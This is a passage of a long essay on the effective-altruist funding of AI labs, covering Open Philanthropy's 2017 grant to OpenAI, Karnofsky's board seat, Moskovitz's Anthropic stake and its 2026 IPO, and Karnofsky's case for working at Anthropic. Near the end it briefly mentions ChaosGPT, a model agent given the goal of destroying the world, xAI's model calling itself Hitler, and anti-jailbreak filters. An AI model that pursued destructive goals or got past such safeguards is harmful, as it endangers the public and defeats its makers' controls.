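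Open Philanthropy's judgment of character is more worrying. It wrote that OpenAI's leaders appeared to share its values to a high degree. Karnofsky lived with two OpenAI employees, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, and was engaged to Amodei's sister, so he probably got much of his picture of the lab from people he already trusted. Amodei and Christiano did care about safety, but they later left, and others, above all Sam Altman, decided what OpenAI became.

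Karnofsky knew that a funder's money changes how people treat him. He told 80,000 Hours that once you become a philanthropist you never tell a bad joke again, because everyone wants your money and laughs anyway. But he also thought that the most valuable information about a field is what people will only tell someone they trust, and he encouraged his staff to have dinner with the people they might fund. On that view, his housemates were an advantage. They may have been, but in such cases someone without those ties should make the final decision. Karnofsky and Cari Tuna normally approved grants together, and Open Philanthropy did not say that he had stepped back from this one.

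### Optimism from a sitting director

Less than a year after Karnofsky joined OpenAI's board, 80,000 Hours asked him whether he had made a useful contribution. He declined to separate his own effect from OpenAI's, saying that a director is part of the organisation and that it would not be appropriate to go through its internal conversations. He was optimistic and said he thought OpenAI's leaders were passionately committed to safety, though they had disagreed with Open Philanthropy many times about what that meant.

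He also said Open Philanthropy would decide whether to renew the grant by asking whether OpenAI was on track to do everything it could for safety, regardless of whether Open Philanthropy deserved any of the credit. Its broader plan in 2017 had been to ask whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did.

Karnofsky's version is reasonable for a funder deciding what to support next, since a good lab is worth supporting whoever made it good. But it doesn't show whether the grant worked. If the lab would have been just as careful without Karnofsky, then S, the risk that the support removed, is zero, and a grant made for the sake of the partnership has not achieved its purpose.

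Karnofsky's optimism is weak evidence either way, because he was an OpenAI director at the time, talking about his colleagues to a careers service that his organisation helped to fund. At the event with MacAskill that year, he mentioned OpenAI among the grants he was excited about, then moved on to others that the audience was less likely to know.

### His later defence

Karnofsky gave his fullest public defence of the grant in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*, which came out in January 2023. He probably recorded it some months earlier, since in it he counts Sam Bankman-Fried among the billionaires who want to do as much good as possible, which he would hardly have said after FTX collapsed in November 2022. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of that month, so the verdict that people still quote very likely predates it.

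Dwarkesh Patel had asked Karnofsky how he thinks about grants that might do harm, and gave OpenAI as an example. Karnofsky answered in general terms that Open Philanthropy tries hard to understand the downsides of a big decision, and goes ahead if the benefits still look larger. He said it does not try to avoid harm at all costs, because everything has side effects, but that it would be irresponsible to enter a field on a theory that a little more homework would have shown to be wrong.

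He then accepted the critics' main premise that, all else being equal, faster progress in AI is bad because it leaves less time to prepare. He denied that this settled the matter, because OpenAI had also done good things and set some important precedents.

Karnofsky did not name the precedents. While he was on the board, OpenAI published a charter in 2018 in which it promised to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead. In 2019 it held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for several months because it feared misuse. Neither did much to slow the race that followed. Non-profit control of the company has lasted better. According to 80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, the non-profit still has direct power over safety decisions and now holds a 26% stake, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware kept the authority to supervise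 the arrangement. But OpenAI was already a non-profit before Karnofsky arrived, and the two attorneys general are a large part of why some of that control remains.

Karnofsky also guessed that OpenAI was more interested in the risks than whatever company would have existed in its place. This is the familiar argument that somebody else would have done it, and he offered no evidence about who that would have been or when they would have started. The argument is more plausible for 2022, when many developers were imitating existing large language models, than for 2015.

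Karnofsky's best point was that the grant should be judged separately from the company. Open Philanthropy did not create OpenAI. Suppose OpenAI adds 5 percentage points to the risk of catastrophe over its lifetime, but would have added 5.5 without Karnofsky on the board. Then the grant did good even though the company did enormous harm. Many critics of the grant skip this step and conclude from OpenAI's behaviour in the 2020s that nobody should have given it money in 2017.

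But the distinction justifies the grant only if the grant did little to strengthen OpenAI. OpenAI may have been able to get the money elsewhere, but the endorsement was harder to replace. A defender on the EA Forum, who thought this was quite likely the best grant Open Philanthropy had ever made, also believed that people with effective altruist motives had sped up AI by six months to three years by working at OpenAI. He did not think the grant was responsible for most of those careers. If it accounts for a twentieth of the effect, it brought AI forward by between nine days and eight weeks. If each lost year adds 1 point of risk, Karnofsky's presence on the board had to reduce risk by between 0.025 and 0.15 points to make up for it. Even a reduction that small would require one director to change something important.

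Karnofsky's overall verdict on the grant is garbled in the transcript. In it, he denies that the grant was among Open Philanthropy's better ones and then adds that it was not among the worse ones either, an addition that only makes sense if he meant to call it one of the better ones. Shortly before, he had rejected the suggestion that the grant was net negative, then added, "but I don't know". He did not call the grant a mistake, and he seems to have thought it was right, though not firmly.

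When an EA Forum reader asked in 2023 what Karnofsky now thought of the grant, another user replied with this passage from the podcast, and the reader took it to mean that he was very uncertain. In a new interview with him that year, 80,000 Hours noted that his wife was the president of Anthropic and that this gave him conflicts of interest. These could bias him for or against the grant. Anthropic competes with OpenAI, which gives him a reason to think badly of OpenAI. But safety-minded people also founded and funded Anthropic, where Karnofsky now works, and if the race made it wrong to back OpenAI, people will say the same about backing Anthropic.

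### What the seat achieved

There is little public evidence of how Karnofsky's board seat affected OpenAI. OpenAI became more cautious about openness, but Open Philanthropy noticed the change before it made the grant, so the seat can't have started it. The charter and the delayed release of GPT-2 date from Karnofsky's time on the board, as do the for-profit arm, Microsoft's first billion dollars and GPT-3. Nobody has shown publicly that he caused any of these, and it would be inconsistent to credit him for the charter without also holding him responsible for the for-profit arm.

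Accounts from people closer to the events are more favorable but vague. An EA Forum commenter who had discussed the matter with Karnofsky said that Karnofsky had made room for safety and governance concerns and got the rest of the leadership to spend time on them. The commenter warned that it is hard to establish what any single director changed and, for legal reasons, doubted that more could be shared. Another user remembered Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, saying that the board seat had led to positive changes that she couldn't describe because of a confidentiality agreement. These second-hand accounts come from the side that made the grant. They are some evidence that Karnofsky did something useful, but they don't show how much.

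It would help to know what Karnofsky did when Dario Amodei and his colleagues asked the board to remove Altman, before they left to start Anthropic. Karnofsky was one of the directors, and Amodei was his brother-in-law. The partnership existed to give a safety-minded funder a say in how OpenAI was run. The lab's most senior safety-minded researchers were asking for the biggest change a board can make, and they didn't get it. Karnofsky may have supported them and lost, or he may have thought they were wrong. He may also have stayed out of it because of the family connection, in which case the conflict of interest kept him from using his seat when it mattered most.

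Karnofsky left OpenAI's board in 2021, citing a potential conflict of interest because his wife had helped to launch Anthropic. Helen Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, joined the board that year, and some people have guessed that Karnofsky recommended her. She was one of the directors who fired Altman in November 2023, and she left the board when he returned a few days later.

A LessWrong commenter argued in 2024 that $30 million for a board seat at what became the leading AI lab still didn't look like such a bad decision. He thought losing the seat destroyed the value of the deal, and he was surprised that people who worried about AI had put so little effort into keeping it. At the start of 2023 about half the board seemed to come from the safety side, and a year later none did.

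I would put less weight on the loss than he did, because a permanent seat was never clearly part of the bargain.

The loss was partly built into the deal. Karnofsky said in 2018 that the seat belonged to Open Philanthropy rather than to him personally, but he told the Dwarkesh Podcast that Open Philanthropy had got it "for a few years". A funder who thinks AI may arrive in twenty years and buys influence for only a few of those years is betting that early decisions will last. The non-profit structure has partly lasted, but the safety-minded board did not.

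The commenter also wondered whether one seat could have been enough, given that Altman could threaten to take the whole company elsewhere. This is a more serious problem for the grant than the loss of the seat. In November 2023 the board had the votes and legal power to dismiss him, but it still lost because most of the staff were ready to follow him to Microsoft. If any fight with Altman would have ended that way, a board seat was worth little more than the chance to persuade people who were willing to listen.

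In July 2023, OpenAI promised to spend 20% of the computing power it had secured so far on alignment over four years, which some also took as a sign of success. An EA Forum user thought that this alone had probably justified the grant. Someone replied that the promise didn't cover computing power OpenAI acquired later, while the amount used to train leading models was multiplying by about 4.2 each year. After four years of such growth, a fifth of the 2023 amount would be less than a thousandth of the new one. In May 2024, OpenAI disbanded the team that was supposed to use the promised computing power.

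### Who should judge the decision

In 2024 a LessWrong user drew a much harsher conclusion than Karnofsky. The user wrote that OpenAI was not putting safety ahead of progress, and that this was the default outcome because people rarely turn down great wealth and power, whatever they have promised. The user also argued that decision makers who suffer no consequences have no reason to do better, so everyone involved in recommending the grant should stay away from decisions about AI safety. Outsiders, in the user's view, should re-examine every major decision those people had taken part in. The user named Karnofsky and Christiano, and quoted the disclosure about the shared house.

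Someone replied that the user had to show that the grant was obviously bad in 2017, and that OpenAI's later conduct doesn't show this. Traders on prediction markets had thought it plausible that Altman would stay out after the board fired him, and if he had, this person argued, the same critics would have praised the governance that the grant paid for. The user conceded a little, but answered that Open Philanthropy had a close relationship with OpenAI and should have known much more than people betting on a website. This is fair, but it doesn't show that Open Philanthropy knew enough in 2017 to expect failure.

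Others worried that if leaders lost their positions whenever a gamble went wrong, future funders would avoid gambles, including good ones. Critics replied that they wanted to think less of people for trusting a company headed for billions in profit despite its obvious incentives, not for having bad luck. The first group answered that funders also make bad bets by doing nothing, and nobody holds them responsible for those, so even a fair loss of trust would make them more timid.

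The proposed investigation prompted a similar argument. A commenter quoted Google's handbook for engineers, which recommends reviews without blame because people hide mistakes when they expect punishment. He argued that an inquiry into the grant would need the help of those who made it, so it was a mistake to call for repercussions first. His opponent pointed out that Google's managers can order a review of their own staff, and asked whom Karnofsky and Christiano answered to. Open Philanthropy funds so much of the field that hardly anyone could compel it to do anything. The commenter accepted that this made a difference, and said he would have more sympathy with a demand for an investigation or a public apology.

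When Karnofsky spoke to MacAskill in 2018, he listed freedom from "accountability to near-term outcomes" among the advantages of his position. That freedom helps a funder back something unpopular that takes twenty years to work. It also lets the funder decide whether anyone looks into a bet that goes badly, which is the real difficulty his opponent had found.

A more moderate participant suggested judging leaders by how they had treated people who disagreed, with more patience for someone who called a decision close and turned out to be wrong than for someone who told critics to go away. Karnofsky does fairly well on this test. Open Philanthropy published its disagreement with OpenAI, cited a hostile essay and disclosed the awkward relationships. He told Patel that the effect of OpenAI was highly debatable. He does worse on a 2022 question about agreements that stop people from criticising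 OpenAI. He said that he had not signed one and didn't know whether OpenAI used them. Two years later it came out that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign such agreements. Karnofsky had left the board before he was asked, but he knew plenty of people he could have checked with.

The call to exclude everyone involved goes further than the evidence, since nobody outside knows what Karnofsky did on the board. That also makes the call for an outside review hard to dismiss. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that Open Philanthropy paid historians to check whether famous successes in philanthropy had happened as people said, and that it would probably have them check its own claim to have helped pass a criminal justice law in Illinois. Historians could review the OpenAI grant in the same way if OpenAI released the former directors from their duty of confidentiality.

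## Dustin Moskovitz on funding OpenAI and investing in Anthropic

The $30 million that Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI came from the fortune of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Moskovitz has said more than Holden Karnofsky about what OpenAI would have done without the money. On the EA Forum, he vouched for Karnofsky's work on OpenAI's board but warned that its effect was hard to establish. He was much more definite in doubting that there had been any harm.

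Moskovitz has faced the same problem with Anthropic. He invested in its first funding round in 2021 and later sat in on its board meetings. When the company went public in November 2026, he told it to slow down.

### OpenAI without the grant

Moskovitz believed that critics wrongly thought the grant had helped start OpenAI. After looking back at messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he put the chance that OpenAI would not have started without Open Philanthropy at "effectively 0%". This is hard to dispute, since OpenAI already existed by the time of the grant.

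He thought that without the grant OpenAI would most likely have had less time before its cash ran out, and so would have raised its next round of money and created its for-profit arm sooner than it did in 2019. He also thought the original donors might have promised more.

An anonymous user replied that most critics imagine an OpenAI that had less money or accepted worse terms from investors, and so moved more slowly, rather than a world without OpenAI. The user, who was setting out the critics' view without fully sharing it, added that a board seat seems a lot to give away, and asked why OpenAI didn't raise the $30 million on better terms if it could have.

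Moskovitz answered that the seat wasn't costly, since young companies normally give seats to their large investors and want to get on well with them. He remembered Altman's attitude as an invitation to join in, with "no worries if not". When the user asked whether this meant the grant had basically no effect on acceleration, he said yes. He said he hoped taking part had slowed things down, and was "quite skeptical" that it had sped them up.

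A gift could slow down a nonprofit lab by giving it less reason to sell shares. OpenAI's for-profit arm let it take Microsoft's money, which paid for much larger models. If the grant postponed that sale, then T, the number of years by which the support brought AI forward, was slightly negative. Karnofsky might also have slowed the lab as a board member, but Moskovitz didn't say which of these he had in mind.

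Altman's relaxed attitude to the grant ("no worries if not") supports Moskovitz's case that it did little harm, but weakens the case that it did much good. If OpenAI could easily have managed without Open Philanthropy's money, the grant did little to speed it up. But Karnofsky would then have had little to bargain with once he was on the board, because threatening not to renew the grant would have had little effect, and he could only have tried to persuade people.

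### Balls from an urn

Another user doubted that the money was so easy to replace. Microsoft invested $1 billion in 2019 because OpenAI had become impressive by then, and the user asked whether OpenAI would have become impressive before running out of cash if it had started with $30 million less. Research at the edge of the field is messy, and if an expensive experiment had gone poorly in 2017, the money left in the bank might have determined whether OpenAI dropped the approach or changed some settings and tried again.

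To make the point sharper, the user compared research to drawing balls from an urn. Each draw costs $1 million and has a 1% chance of producing a winning ball, which stands for a model so good that large investors want to pay for the next one. The chance that all of n draws fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself n times, so the chance of at least one winner is

1 − 0.99ⁿ

The value of 30 extra draws depends heavily on how many the lab could already afford:

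| Money without the grant | Chance of a winner | Chance with $30 million more | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30 million | 26.0% | 45.3% | 19.3 |
| $100 million | 63.4% | 72.9% | 9.5 |
| $300 million | 95.1% | 96.4% | 1.3 |
| $1 billion | 99.996% | 99.997% | 0.001 |

If a lab has $100 million, the grant raises its chance of finding a winner by almost ten percentage points. If it has $1 billion, the grant raises that chance by only about 1 in 90,000, because the lab will almost certainly find a winner anyway. The user accepted this and said that the increase must be small if OpenAI had access to much more than $30 million.

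Moskovitz called it a bad analogy. He asked why success had to be all or nothing, when a lab with less to show could raise less money at a lower valuation. He argued that if the $30 million mattered, OpenAI without it would have needed to raise only $30 million, not $1 billion, when its runway ended. That sum, at any valuation, would have kept it going until it had the more impressive model. He also said that OpenAI could in theory have drawn on "up to $1B" in grants from its original funders, including Musk.

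Moskovitz was drawing on his experience as a board member at Vicarious, one of the companies openly trying to build general AI in those years. He had watched it raise several rounds as a pure research lab. He wrote that this took "someone getting excited about the story" and some smaller milestones along the way. When Vicarious later earned a little revenue from robotics, investors valued it less.

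This answer weakens the urn comparison. A lab that draws 100 losing balls from the urn has nothing, but a real lab still has its staff, its reputation and some partial results after 100 failed experiments. If such a lab could persuade someone to pay for 30 more draws four times out of five, the grant would add only a fifth of the 9.5 points, or about two. But Vicarious kept finding investors without ever leading the field, so it shows that a lab can survive on modest sums, but not that a lab with less money does equally well.

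### How much of the billion arrived

Moskovitz's point about the $1 billion doesn't hold up. When OpenAI launched in 2015, it announced that a group of funders had committed that sum, though it expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. According to tax filings that TechStory examined, donors gave its non-profit $133.2 million from its founding through 2021, and YC Research, one of the funders on the original list, gave nothing. OpenAI's own figures, which BTW Media reported, come to about the same total, with less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from everyone else.

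Musk has given conflicting figures over the years for his donations to OpenAI. Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* describes the launch announcement as a promise by Musk himself to eventually donate as much as $1 billion, and cites a 2023 post in which he put his gifts at $100 million. Under questioning in the 2026 trial of his lawsuit against OpenAI, he accepted that he had mentioned a billion dollars and said he gave $38 million, AIChief reported.

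The $133.2 million presumably includes Open Philanthropy's $30 million, since OpenAI received the grant in those years. Without it, OpenAI would have had about $103 million, which is very close to the amount in the second row of the table. The 1% chance and the price of a draw are still invented, but the user was closer than Moskovitz on how much money was available.

OpenAI gained $10 million a year from Open Philanthropy just as it lost $20 million a year from Musk. Musk made his last quarterly payment of $5 million in May 2017, two months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant. Altman testified that Musk stopped because he did not get his way in talks about a for-profit company, and The Mendocino Voice reported Altman as saying that this left OpenAI with an extremely short runway. Musk said that he had lost confidence in OpenAI's leaders.

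The next year went badly too. OpenAI hoped to raise $100 million in 2018 but raised just under $50 million, according to *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle*, a running account of the trial, and Altman told the court that they had been running the organisation "on a shoestring". Fortune (2026) found in the non-profit's tax filings that it spent $51 million that year. Open Philanthropy's $10 million was therefore about a fifth of both the money raised and the money spent.

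Moskovitz suggested that other donors might have filled the gap. One of the other major donors in 2018 was Alameda Research, the trading firm of Sam Bankman-Fried, who was also an effective altruist. If another effective altruist would have replaced Moskovitz's money, then even though his own gift was replaceable, the movement's support was not.

The trial also produced evidence for Moskovitz's main claim, that without the grant OpenAI would have turned to investors sooner. OpenAI's account of the dispute shows that the founders were already discussing a for-profit arm in 2017. OPB's *OpenAI's Sam Altman takes the stand to fend off Elon Musk's accusations* (2026) reports that Musk wanted control of the new company and the other founders refused. Musk left the board in February 2018, and the remaining directors then approved the plan.

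The grant can't have delayed all this by much. By early 2019, when OpenAI set up the for-profit company, it had probably received two of the three yearly payments from Open Philanthropy. At OpenAI's 2018 rate of spending, that $20 million would have lasted a little under five months. OpenAI could hardly have brought in investors before the argument with Musk was over, so without the money it might have made the change in late 2018 at the earliest.

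It is less clear than Moskovitz assumed that an earlier sale would have sped up OpenAI's progress. If OpenAI had gone to investors several months sooner, it would have had less to show them. Suppose it had raised $300 million at the end of 2018 and then not received Microsoft's $1 billion in mid-2019. It would have had more money than it actually did for half a year, but less in 2020, the year of GPT-3. Nobody can say whether the early speedup would have outweighed the later slowdown, though both would have been a matter of months. Moskovitz's hope that the grant slowed OpenAI is reasonable, but the evidence doesn't rule out that the grant sped it up.

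His argument is also only about money. Some critics think OpenAI wanted Open Philanthropy's endorsement more than its money, because the endorsement brought in recruits and made public criticism less likely. No other funder had the same standing among people who worried about AI.

### The starting gun

In 2025 Moskovitz stepped down as chief executive of Asana, the software company he co-founded after Facebook, partly to work on AI safety. He discussed the subject that October in Stratechery's *An Interview with Asana Founder Dustin Moskovitz about AI, SaaS, and Safety*. The interviewer, Ben Thompson, a technology business writer who is critical of effective altruism, suggested that OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back its language model GPT-2 now looked quaint.

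Moskovitz disagreed. He didn't think any researcher had feared GPT-2 might take over the world. He said the danger was that the release "accelerated the race, it was the starting gun". OpenAI had publicly cited fear of misuse, so this is his own interpretation, and one that is harsher on OpenAI.

It is also awkward for his view of the grant. OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, before it had a for-profit arm or any money from Microsoft. Donations had paid for the model, and about a fifth of the previous year's donations came from him and Tuna. Moskovitz thus believes that OpenAI started the AI race when his foundation was one of its major donors, but that the foundation's money did not speed anything up. Both can be true if OpenAI would have found the missing fifth somewhere else, which is a large assumption for a year when it raised half of what it wanted.

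Moskovitz had been investing in AI since 2012, when he backed Vicarious. He and Tuna were also beginning to donate in circles close to the EA community, where the danger of AI was already a big concern. His reaction was "That's sci-fi". He thought developers would keep a powerful system on machines with no outside connection and turn it off if there was a problem. He now calls this reasoning dumb, because the first thing developers do with a new system is connect it to the internet, and the most impressive demonstrations are the ones with the fewest controls. He mentioned ChaosGPT, a program somebody built from a language model and gave the goal of destroying the world. He said that ten years ago people would have replied that they would never give a machine such a goal, but other people will.

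His doubts about the technology lasted even longer. In the GPT-2 period he said that such models couldn't do maths, would never scale and were "stochastic parrots", meaning systems that string words together without understanding. He had framed these claims so that events could prove them wrong, and when he went back to check, he found he had been "totally wrong". Few people in this debate have described testing themselves in this way, and his having done so is a good reason to take his later worries seriously.

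But it also means that Moskovitz, the donor behind the OpenAI grant, did not expect the approach OpenAI was about to pursue to work. Someone who thinks that language models will never scale has little reason to fear that money will help them scale sooner. Karnofsky, who made the case for the grant, took seriously the possibility of powerful AI within twenty years, so Moskovitz's doubts can't fully explain why that case left out the risk of speeding up AI development. But they suggest that Moskovitz was unlikely to notice the omission.

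Thompson raised a broader complaint with Moskovitz, that giving millions to effective altruists enables all of them, including those with naive plans. Moskovitz replied that there is no single EA organisation, that people in the movement fight with one another, and that "We give particular orgs money to do particular things". This is a fair answer about most of his grants, but the one to OpenAI was for general support.

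He also said he had learned from the last decade to appreciate "Moloch", which is what rationalists call competition that pushes everyone towards a result none of them wants. Most of what he had once thought would keep AI safe depended on developers choosing caution when their competitors did not. If he is right, backing one careful developer does less good than it seems, because competition will put pressure on that developer too.

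### An observer at Anthropic

Thompson had asked Moskovitz whether running a company that has to adopt AI quickly was in tension with being the best-known donor to AI safety. Asana, which Moskovitz still chairs, sells AI features and has two leading labs among its customers. "Superficially, yes," he said, but he thought going more slowly would be better for everyone. He expected something "pretty bad" to happen, which would scare people off AI and hurt both Asana and the labs.

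He had been an early donor to OpenAI and was a board observer at Anthropic, attending board meetings without a vote. He found it harder to decide whether a lab that creates capabilities is also creating dangerous ones. He thought this risk exists even in research done purely for safety, such as interpretability, which tries to work out what is happening inside a model. He compared it to biology, where the same experiment can help to make a vaccine or a weapon. People at Anthropic and Open Philanthropy know this problem well, and he said it was something "we talk about a lot", but that he did not "feel super resolved on" it.

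He was far more confident about OpenAI, where he could argue that his money had changed very little. The same argument would apply to Anthropic. Its founders had led the work on GPT-3, and investors who like a good story and a strong team would probably have funded them. If so, his investment did no harm, but he also can't take credit for a safety-minded lab that would have existed anyway. If his money did matter to Anthropic's survival, he shares responsibility for everything that followed, both the benefits and the parts he dislikes.

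Even if a hedge fund would gladly have bought Moskovitz's shares, it still matters who owns them when they become valuable, because he can give the proceeds away. Jaan Tallinn has given the longest defense of this policy.

Two of his other remarks make the harm look larger. He said that every lab was using Anthropic's tools to write code, which he called "really crazy". He also saw little technical advantage that one lab could keep from the others. If both are true, a good coding assistant from the most careful company speeds up the least careful one within months. In 2021, an investor could have imagined Anthropic as a place for safety research with a modest business attached, but by 2025, by Moskovitz's description, it was supplying its competitors with coding tools.

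The investment also gave Moskovitz little control over Anthropic. Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI had come with a voting seat on the board, but at Anthropic Moskovitz could only listen and give advice. Any effect the investment had on safety therefore depended on the founders' choices.

### Where the shares went

Moskovitz and Tuna no longer own their Anthropic shares personally. In *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife*, Coacci (2025) reported for Fortune that the couple had moved a $500 million stake into a non-profit vehicle that would reinvest the returns. A spokesman later said they did this in early 2025 so that neither would profit from selling the stock. He would not name the non-profit.

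"Our Anthropic shares are entirely in our foundation — no personal benefit," Moskovitz wrote, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted*. Alexander Berger, who runs Coefficient Giving, wrote that the shares had not literally gone there. The latest tax filing from Good Ventures, the couple's main foundation, lumps its private investments together and doesn't mention Anthropic. So the couple appear to have given away their whole stake, but the public doesn't know who holds it.

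The size of the stake is also uncertain. Protos reported that Forbes has estimated it at no more than 0.8% of the company. A 0.8% stake would be worth more than $7 billion at the $965 billion valuation investors gave Anthropic in May 2026, and $14 billion at its $1.75 trillion value after the first day of trading. The actual stake may be worth less, because 0.8% is an upper limit and the company has sold new shares since.

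Giving the shares away removes the couple's personal interest in Anthropic's success, but their philanthropy still has one, because the non-profit has more to spend when the share price rises. In September 2026 a Substack author, Kevin Bass, accused Anthropic of profiting from this arrangement. He claimed that Moskovitz's shares help fund foundations that support METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), the non-profit that tests Anthropic's models for dangerous abilities, and that METR's reviews were suspiciously favourable. The post drew nearly five million views. Protos said it had not checked the claims.

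The worry is partly fair, because Moskovitz is the largest funder of AI safety groups and has had a large stake in one of the companies they examine. An evaluator that depends on him has a reason to be careful about criticising that company. METR refuses payment from the labs, although they let it use their models free of charge, and its recent findings don't seem to favour them. In November, the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup* (2026) reported METR's conclusion that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, largely because AI was doing more of the work. A company promising to go slowly would not want an evaluator to publish that in the weeks before its shares went on sale.

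### "To promote safety, not racing"

Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026, raising a record $81.3 billion, with another $26 billion from a private sale, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). The New York Times published a statement from Moskovitz the same day, and Matrice Jacobine (2026) copied much of the article to LessWrong in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. "Cari and I invested in Anthropic to promote safety, not racing," Moskovitz said. He thought AI was moving too fast, and that Anthropic and everyone else on the frontier should slow down. The article said he had "served as" a board observer, which may mean that he had given up the role. It also reported that he had fallen out with OpenAI's leaders as the company became more of a business.

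His position had shifted in a year. In the Stratechery interview he had distanced himself from effective altruists who want a pause and pointed out that he had not signed the open letter asking for one, though he already thought the labs should go more slowly. In 2026 he was still asking for less than a pause, but he was now asking it of Anthropic by name, a company he had helped to start, on the most profitable day in its history. He was also arguing against the interests of his own non-profit, since a slower Anthropic would probably be worth less, and this makes his statement more believable than most of what investors say about their companies.

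Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, would reply that the company is doing what Moskovitz asks. He told CNBC that AI's help with research was like a machine that lets someone who used to drive at 60 miles an hour drive at 200, and that Anthropic had decided to drive at perhaps 90 and use the rest of the gain for safety. He also promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that the company's systems are safe. But Moskovitz was asking for less speed, and 90 miles an hour, taken literally, is still 50% faster than before. METR estimates that the company has doubled its speed.

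Moskovitz defended his investment in Anthropic by explaining his intentions, and did not call it a mistake. Yudkowsky, who judges people by the results of what they do, would not accept that defence. Musk defended founding OpenAI in much the same way. If Moskovitz invested to promote safety and thinks that Anthropic is racing, then at least part of what he wanted from the investment has not happened. He may still believe that the frontier would be worse without Anthropic, and his appeal to "everyone else" suggests that he doesn't expect one company to fix the problem by stopping alone.

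Shareholders do have some power over how Anthropic handles such choices. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body meant to keep the company to its mission, can appoint four of its seven directors. NPR reports that Anthropic can dissolve the trust if all seven founders and a majority of the voting shareholders agree. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, described how this might happen if founders and employees sided against the trustees in a dispute over whether to delay a powerful model for a few months of extra tests. If the shares that Moskovitz and Tuna gave to a non-profit carry votes, they could count for or against the trust. The couple won't name the non-profit, so outsiders can't ask how it would vote.

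## Holden Karnofsky and Joe Carlsmith on joining Anthropic

Moskovitz wanted Anthropic and all its rivals to slow down. Holden Karnofsky would like that too, but he thinks Anthropic would do harm if it slowed down alone. He has worked there since January 2025, advising the company on the risks of future AI systems. Joe Carlsmith, who had spent nearly seven years at Open Philanthropy, joined that November. Both have publicly explained their decisions at length, including reasons to doubt them.

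Karnofsky made his case in *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an 80,000 Hours interview that Rob Wiblin recorded with him in July 2025. He warned listeners that he was "not exactly a neutral party", since his wife is Anthropic's president. Her position was also one of his reasons for taking the job. He said that a non-profit's great asset is its independence, and that nobody would see him as independent no matter where he worked.

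### Tigers in the wilderness

Many people who fear AI think of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each lab does better by racing, whatever the others do, although all of them would prefer that everyone slowed down. On this view, anyone who joins a lab adds to the problem. Karnofsky accepts the moral rule behind this complaint, that an act can be wrong because the world would be better if people who think like you didn't do it. He gave littering as an example.

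Karnofsky denies that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, and said that someone who fights off tigers that are trying to kill him has not defected in one. Too many people in the race, he said, don't believe in the risks or don't mind them. Some might happily accept a 10% chance of destroying the world in return for a 10% chance of building the most successful business in history. He said they would be delighted if Anthropic withdrew, and would find it easier to recruit.

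Karnofsky said policy-level reasoning didn't help, because there was little or no correlation between his own choice to leave the race and anyone else's. That is right about the tigers, but it leaves out the donors and researchers who share his worries and are weighing the same choice. He dealt with them in a separate thought experiment, in which everyone in the world who thinks AI is extremely dangerous and wants it to move much more slowly stayed away from AI companies. He expected progress to slow only slightly, because the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent. He would welcome the slower pace, but on balance he thought the world would be worse off.

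So Karnofsky does reason about the whole group of people like him, and concludes that it should stay. In terms of the formula from the first section, he thinks the group's T is small and its S more than makes up for it, but he gave no figure for either. A defender of the OpenAI grant guessed a range of six months to three years. If the truth is near the top of that range, "slight" is the wrong word.

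Wiblin suggested that the prisoner's dilemma might once have described the AI race well. In 2019 the race was mostly between OpenAI and DeepMind, with Anthropic joining in 2021, and the leaders of all three were more anxious about AI than most who came later. Karnofsky called this "directionally true". If people like him had withdrawn ten years earlier, he said, they would have caused a much bigger slowdown, though still a moderate one. He thought that some people who claimed to want a slower pace hadn't really meant it, and that other researchers were close to noticing the same things about AI.

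He also thought that a delay was worth less then, because nobody would have done much with the extra time. This is the nearest he came in the interview to judging the early support for the labs. By this reasoning, the early support could have added less risk than today's safety-minded staff do, even if it sped AI up more. For example, if the early support brought AI forward by two years, when each lost year added 0.2 points of risk, it added 0.4 points. If today's staff bring AI forward by three months, when each lost year adds 2 points, they add 0.5 points.

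This defence has two problems. An early delay would have pushed back everything after it, giving governments and universities two more years to prepare before ChatGPT appeared. Karnofsky could answer that they only started preparing because of ChatGPT. The second problem is harder for him to answer. He told Wiblin that around 2016 people in AI safety could do little except theorise and raise awareness, and had no good way to tell whether their work was helping. If a year of safety work was worth so little then, the safety work that the early support paid for was worth little too. Any good the support did must have come later, through the positions and reputations it gave people.

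### What a leading lab can do

In favor of joining, Karnofsky argues that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a company with some of the best models. Such a company can work out precautions and make them cheap enough for its rivals to copy. It can attract talented people by being careful, which pushes rivals to be careful too. It can also watch how powerful models behave and tell the public what it finds.

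Karnofsky's best example of a cheap precaution is Constitutional Classifiers, which are filters that make it much harder to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into helping with something its makers have forbidden. It took Anthropic's researchers effort to get the filters working and more effort to make them cheap. He compared the process to solar power, which needed subsidised research at first and then became competitive on its own.

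Karnofsky has seen a similar plan work in another field. When Open Philanthropy started funding work on farm animals, many campaigners were handing out leaflets about veganism or hoping for a legal ban on factory farming. The advocates it funded asked grocers and fast-food companies to promise to buy only cage-free eggs. Companies agreed quickly because the change was cheap. He estimated adherence at about half, maybe more, and considered this the most successful thing Open Philanthropy had done. He said that people who work this way have to be comfortable with making a situation better without making it good.

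Wiblin objected that safety might depend on the least careful company. If the lab with the best model is also the most reckless, it doesn't matter how careful the others are, and a terrorist who wants help with a biological weapon can look for the model with the weakest safeguards. He also doubted that pressure works on every company. Elon Musk's company xAI had recently released an update that made its model identify as Hitler, and despite the press coverage, the company was still in business and hiring.

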